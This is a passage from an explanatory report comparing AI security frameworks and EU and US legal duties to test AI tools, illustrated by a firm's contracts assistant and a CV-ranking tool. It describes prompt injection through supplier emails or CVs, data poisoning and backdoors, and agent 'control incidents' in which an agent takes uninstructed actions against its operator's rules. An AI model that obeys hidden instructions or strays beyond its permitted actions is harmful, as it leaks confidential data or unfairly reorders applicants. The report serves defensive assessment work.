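The middle layer connects AI to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes for all of an organisation's systems. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds AI-specific considerations to those outcomes in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first is directly relevant to assessing the contracts assistant.

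This document, IR 8596, is a preliminary draft that NIST published on 16 December 2025 and left open for comment until 30 January 2026. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026, but the status on its renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, is still "Reviewing Comments". A supplier that claims to follow the profile is therefore following a text that could change a good deal.

The draft attaches the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" to many outcomes, meaning that AI adds nothing new to them. For example, encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting any other stored file. Commenters found the phrase ambiguous. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an April workshop, proposed replacing it with a statement that NIST had identified no AI-specific considerations for the organisation's security programme.

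NIST considered a longer definition of the phrase that included a reminder to apply existing safeguards to AI components, their connections, and their "output and action channels", but preferred a shorter one without it. The longer version would have been more useful to the manufacturing firm, because its assistant could do the most damage through an action channel, the right to send email.

#### The control overlays

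The most detailed layer of guidance consists of overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one type of system. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the overlays build on SP 800-53 because many organisations already apply its controls to their other software and have processes for checking them.

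NIST has been slow to publish the overlays. It first aimed to release a draft early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) instead released an annotated outline for predictive AI and moved the first drafts to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. It renamed the project on 20 October 2026, and the updated page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered only the August 2025 concept paper and that outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027, if resources allow.

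The outline still gives an idea of what the overlays will contain. Under least privilege, it suggests that organisations give AI services their own unshared identities and restrict each account to specific datasets and computing resources. Organisations would scan for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals they set themselves. NIST also writes that organisations are not expected to deploy models that miss the quality metrics they have defined, which makes deployment conditional on thresholds that each organisation chooses.

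The firm can't simply apply this outline to the contracts assistant, because predictive AI differs from a language model in ways that matter for security. Under one proposed control, software examines incoming data for system commands, much as security tools look for SQL injection. This can catch commands aimed at the software around a model, but it does not defend against prompt injection, for the reasons David C gives. Even one of the outline's own examples, a system that screens job applicants' CVs, would be exposed to prompt injection if it used a language model.

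The assistant will need the volumes on generative AI and on agents, which come third and fifth in NIST's planned order. For now, the firm could use the existing catalogue for accounts, logs and network limits, and take its prompt injection tests from elsewhere.

### Guidance on threats, data and agents

Several other documents explain attacks and countermeasures without setting requirements. ISO and IEC published one of them, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October 2026. It is meant to help organisations of every size understand, detect and mitigate threats specific to AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2026). Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, it does not set requirements for certification. The summary quoted in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* lists data poisoning and model theft among the threats covered and describes established security practices as still essential.

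#### Joint guidance from national agencies

In 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which were endorsed by agencies from 18 countries. The guidelines advise providers of AI systems, including those that build on somebody else's model, to release a system only after an appropriate and effective security evaluation, such as red teaming (simulated attacks). They discuss prompt injection and data poisoning. The British code drew on them, and through it they also influenced the European standard.

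The agencies' joint guidance of May 2025 covers three data risks: data from suppliers and other outside sources, data that someone has maliciously modified, and drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. For its old correspondence, the firm can apply the guidance's advice on tracking sources, signing data and quarantining files whose hashes don't match. An organisation could follow all of the guidance and still be open to prompt injection, because an authentic supplier email can contain a hostile instruction.

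#### Agents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents that involve AI agents. They wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports several that resemble the steps of a pre-deployment assessment:

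- Test the controls on an agent, with both people and AI systems as attackers, before relying on them.
- Define which actions and systems are within the agent's scope, and plant decoys outside it to reveal when it strays.
- Have independent auditors assess the controls and monitors.
- Start a training run, test or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

The document centres on what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's rules. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action counts as instructed whether the instruction came from the operator or an attacker. So if a supplier's hidden instruction made the contracts assistant email out a competitor's prices, the leak would not be a control incident. Behaviour from a planted backdoor would not be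 one either.

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and objects that the practices overlook the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The exclusion is reasonable as a definition, because an attack on an AI system is already a cybersecurity incident, and separating it from an agent's own misconduct helps investigators find the cause. But it is a poor guide for the first hour after a leak, when the firm may know only that the assistant sent something it shouldn't have. The firm needs one procedure for stopping the assistant and preserving its logs, whatever the cause.

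On 27 October NIST published ten principles for managing AI agents' identities and access, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. It should leave a record that it can't alter. NIST treats prompt injection as one of the threats and describes guardrails alone as "insufficient". To stop a confused deputy, it recommends combining least privilege with access decisions that ordinary software makes by fixed rules. The restricted contracts assistant already works this way, because software, not the model, decides which contract it may open. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't meet all ten principles.

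### How much testing is enough?

These frameworks call for organisations to test, evaluate or verify, but rarely specify how much is enough. The firm could satisfy the European standard's provision on testing before deployment, as written, with 20 attacks copied from a public list, which is far too few to rule out a serious weakness.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on its preliminary Cyber AI Profile. Its summary of them includes a suggestion to agree on minimum standards for areas such as activity records, lists of system settings, provenance checks, rules for agents' privileges, and tests of whether a system can recover. NIST was inclined to make the profile less prescriptive. The draft had given each outcome one of three priority levels, and in April 2026 NIST preferred to remove the levels entirely.

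Its main argument is that a general baseline has to fit hospitals, shops and power companies, whose priorities differ. It also points out that priorities for AI change quickly, and that an organisation might use this profile alongside another with conflicting priorities. A low rating could do harm, because a security manager might struggle to get money for something critical to their organisation.

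There are strong arguments against setting one numerical threshold for all AI tools. A rule that no attack may succeed in 300 attempts would be too strict for a tool that summarises public web pages and too lenient for one that pays invoices. Meeting the threshold would also mean less each year as attackers improved, and standards bodies can't keep up. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* attributes ISO's slow processes to the effort of getting everyone to agree, and gives ISO/IEC 27090 as an example. Work on that standard began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, but it was not published until October 2026.

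But the suggestion in NIST's summary concerned records, permissions and recovery, not a universal success rate. Ordinary software controls most of these, and an assessor can check them on almost any system with a yes-or-no answer. A hospital and a shop can both show which functions an agent's account may use and that they can restore yesterday's version. NIST's argument about differing priorities is much weaker against minimum standards of this kind.

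A framework could also standardise what an organisation reports without prescribing the result. It could require every test report to state who the attacker was, what access they had, how many attempts they made, how many different ideas those attempts were based on, what counted as success and which pass mark the organisation had chosen beforehand. A report on the firm's 20 copied attacks would still conform, but any customer who read it could see how little the test established. Small organisations might find even this a burden, although it would add perhaps a page to a test they have to run anyway. The requirement would fit naturally in ETSI's document on conformity assessment.

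Vague guidance puts organisations at risk as well as their customers. In Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm expects that the voluntary profile could become a benchmark for regulators and for people who sue after a breach. An organisation might then learn what counted as enough testing only after an incident. Its best protection is to record, before launch, why it chose its number of test attempts and its pass marks.

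### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Status | Addressed to | Testing before deployment | Data poisoning | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published December 2025; testable requirements | Developers, system operators, data custodians | Required | Named | Named in the introduction only |
| UK Code of Practice | Published January 2025; voluntary | Organisations that develop or deploy AI | Named | Named | Named in the introduction |
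| ISO/IEC 27001 | 2022 edition; certifiable management system | Any organisation | Named for software in general | Not named | Not named |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023; certifiable management system | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Named as verification and validation | Named as an example in its guidance | Not named |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Published 2023; voluntary; under revision | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | Named | Named | Not named |
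| NIST Generative AI Profile | Published July 2024; voluntary | The same, for generative AI | Named as a main topic | Named | Named |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft of December 2025; NIST is reviewing comments | Organisations that use AI or face attackers who do | Not final | Not final | Not final |
| NIST control overlays | Concept paper and one outline, for predictive AI | Organisations that use SP 800-53; AI developers | Named in the outline | Named in the outline | Not named in the outline |
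| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published October 2026; guidance | Organisations that develop or use AI | Not named in its summary | Named | Not named in its summary |
| Joint guidelines on secure AI development | Published November 2023; advice | Providers of AI systems | Named | Named | Named |
| Joint guidance on AI data security | Published May 2025; advice | Organisations that use data to train or run AI | Named as a stage of the life cycle | Named | Outside its subject |
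| Joint practices on agent incidents | Published October 2026; voluntary | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate agents | Named, for controls on agents | Planted backdoors fall outside its definition of an incident | Falls outside its definition of an incident |

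## Legal duties to test AI systems for security

ETSI's standard and NIST's frameworks are voluntary for the manufacturing firm, and few laws explicitly require anyone to test the security of an AI tool before launch. The broadest of these laws, the European Union's AI Act, requires it only for certain uses. If the firm is based in the EU, its duties under the Act depend on what it uses the tool for and whether it supplied the tool or only uses it.

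### Providers and deployers

The AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A firm that builds a tool for its own staff is both a provider and a deployer, because "putting into service" includes a provider's own first use.

The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as lifts. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure but does not list drafting emails to suppliers.

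### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

The European Commission publishes the Act online with a page for each article. The European Commission's *Article 15* page contains the main security duty. A high-risk system must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the safeguards must address flaws in the model and four kinds of attack:

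- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks

Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but the general duty seems to cover it. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV to alter the system's output. The applicant is authorised to submit a CV, but not to decide how the system scores it. A provider that tested for the listed attacks but ignored hidden instructions would struggle to argue that its system was resilient.

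Article 15 requires a result but does not prescribe a method. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance. The firm did something similar when it set pass marks for the contracts assistant. The Act does not specify how many attacks a system must resist. For recruitment tools and most other uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a tool can reach customers without any outside body seeing the test results.

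### What the deployer must do

A deployer's duties begin mostly when it starts using the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a serious risk
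- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

Unlike ETSI's standard, Article 26 doesn't require a deployer to test the system's security before using it. An organisation could comply without finding out whether its own settings, data connections and permissions make a well-tested product easy to attack.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

An organisation can take on a provider's duties without selling anything. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways:

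- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last is the easiest to do by accident. If a firm subscribes to a general chat assistant and a personnel manager sets it up to rank job applicants, the firm has probably become the provider of a high-risk system, even though the manager wrote no code and trained no model.

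The meaning of "substantial modification" is less clear. In general, it is a change that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the term.

A new provider needs information that only the original provider has. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July to spell out what the original provider must share, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to share any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The firm should therefore read a supplier's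 terms before it adapts a product for hiring.

If the firm builds its own high-risk system on a supplier's model, the firm and the supplier must also agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier will provide. A firm that can't get such an agreement should choose another model.

#### Fine-tuning

The Act does not say who is responsible for a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) after someone fine-tunes it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a working threshold under which whoever modifies the model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

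Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Suppose the firm's 10,000 pairs of emails contain 5 million tokens, and the AI supplier runs a model with 100 billion parameters over them three times. The computation is

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10⁷ = 9 × 10¹⁸ operations.

If the original model took 10²⁵ operations, a third of that is about 370,000 times what the firm used. The firm would not become the provider of the model, but it could still be the provider of a high-risk system built on it.

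### Testing the underlying model

The Act also requires companies that develop the most capable models to do some security testing. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* states that the law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though this threshold is under review.

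The Commission has begun to check how companies handle these risks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission requested information about companies' safety and security measures in late August and was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies in October. The requests did not imply that any company had broken the rules.

This duty helps the manufacturing firm only to a limited extent, because it is meant to find and reduce risks to public health, public security or society as a whole. A model could pass every such test and still email one supplier's prices to another. The firm may benefit more from a duty that applies to a wider range of general-purpose models and requires providers to tell companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limits.

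### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them because the necessary standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including adversarial testing | 2 August 2025; the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
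| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed. Legislators rejected an earlier proposal to tie the dates to the publication of standards, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

The exception for older systems matters more in practice. If a high-risk system is already in service when the rules start to apply, they cover it only after a significant change to its design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the new security duties, at least for a time. The exemption may not last long for tools built on a supplier's model, because suppliers withdraw old models and replacing a tool's model could well count as a significant change.

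#### The missing cybersecurity standard

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. Once the EU lists the standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Providers could then rely on the standard to show that they comply with Article 15.

The draft cybersecurity standard is prEN 18282, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Its summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* repeats Article 15's list of attacks almost word for word, so it doesn't mention prompt injection either. The public consultation in Germany closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that it keeps updated, the only harmonised standard for the Act to have appeared by 21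 October was one on quality management.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) have tried to speed up the work. If national members approve a draft during the consultation, it can skip the final vote, and the drafting committee addresses their comments in the next version. This could leave known faults in the first edition. Until the standard is published, providers have to justify their own tests. ETSI's EN 304 223 can help them design those tests, but following it does not give them the legal presumption.

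### Laws that cover AI tools without naming them

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to organisations that process personal data, whatever software they use. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk for the people concerned, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing, assessing and evaluating the effectiveness of security measures. An organisation will struggle to show that it has such a process if its AI tool can read personal data and it never checks whether an outsider could use the tool to extract that data.

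The GDPR binds deployers directly, so an organisation can't leave all security testing to its AI supplier. But the law doesn't prescribe an adversarial test, and the amount of testing depends on the possible harm to individuals. A tool that reads patients' records needs more testing than one that reads business telephone numbers.

Banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. All but the smallest must conduct appropriate tests at least once a year on every computer system that supports a critical or important function. The testers must be independent, though they can be employees. If a bank uses an AI agent to process payments, the annual tests must cover it. The bank decides which tests are appropriate, but a conventional penetration test could easily miss an instruction hidden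 in an invoice.

### The United States

US federal agencies must test high-impact AI before deploying it and prepare plans to reduce its risks. These are minimum practices under memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. High-impact AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

Under the memorandum, an agency that lacks access to the model or its data must use other methods, such as querying the service and observing the outputs. A private buyer faces the same limits. The testing is mainly meant to show how the system will perform in real use, so an agency that ran only ordinary cases might learn little about the system's resistance to attack.

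Private companies have no equivalent general duty under federal law, but some states and sectors have their own rules. New York's financial regulator requires the companies it supervises to have procedures for assessing or testing the security of software they obtain from outside. These companies must also update their risk assessment when new technology materially changes their cyber risk. In October 2024, the regulator published guidance on applying these rules to AI.

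President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

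The government's assessments under the order are also meant to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities, such as how well it could break into other systems. A company connecting the model to a mailbox instead needs to know how easily an outsider could mislead it. None of the frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 is law.

### Which duties apply to the contracts assistant?

The manufacturing firm is a provider under the AI Act because it built the contracts assistant and put it into service for its own use. But answering suppliers is not a high-risk use, so Articles 9, 15 and 26 don't apply. The firm still has to help its employees understand AI, and it may have to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists exceptions to the duty to tell people, for simple automated responses and for tools that help a person who delivers the final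 reply. The restricted version of the assistant probably falls under these exceptions. The open version would have needed a notice because it sent its own replies.

The GDPR applies because suppliers' emails contain names and contact details. The firm needs to test the safeguards that protect this data, but a modest test could be enough, since a leak of business phone numbers would usually do little harm.

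DORA doesn't apply to a manufacturer, but the EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity might, because it covers medium-sized and large makers of products such as machinery, vehicles and electronics. The national laws that implement it require these companies to have procedures for assessing whether their security measures work.

The firm's main worry is that the assistant will reveal a competitor's prices. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR requires the firm to test for that, but its confidentiality agreements with suppliers give it a stronger legal reason to do so. The firm also needed the 300 attempts to extract prices in order to make a sensible decision.

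### If the firm screens job applicants

Suppose the personnel department wants a similar tool to read CVs and rank applicants. The European Commission gives a nearly identical case as an example of a high-risk system. In its example, recruiters can review and override the rankings but still use them as a primary input to their decisions. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, an analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines, confirms that human involvement alone doesn't change the classification. The firm could avoid the high-risk category by giving the tool a narrower job, such as scheduling interviews or organising CVs in a searchable database.

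| Duty | Contracts assistant | Ranking tool the firm buys | Ranking tool the firm builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it resilient and test it before launch (AI Act, Articles 9 and 15) | No | The seller's duty, from 2 December 2027 | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Oversee it, monitor it and keep logs (AI Act, Article 26) | No | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Regularly test the protection of personal data (GDPR, Article 32) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
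| Assess the risks to individuals before use (GDPR, Article 35) | Probably not | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |

The firm wouldn't need to do the separate fundamental-rights assessment that the AI Act requires of some deployers. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, that duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems.

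The ranking tool would also be harder to secure than the contracts assistant. Narrow permissions did most to protect the firm's prices, but they wouldn't stop an instruction hidden in a CV from changing the ranking, which would cause harm even if the tool couldn't open other files or send anything. Human review may not correct the ranking either, since a recruiter who reads only the top five CVs won't see an applicant who dropped to sixth place. To meet Article 15, the firm would have to show that hidden text doesn't change the order, which depends much more on the model and on how the software prepares each CV than on permissions.

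If the firm launches the tool in early 2027, Article 15 of the EU AI Act will not yet apply, and the exception for older systems may delay it further. The GDPR will apply as soon as the tool processes its first CV. The firm should also run the attack tests before launch, because an applicant can hide an instruction in a CV whether or not Article 15 applies.
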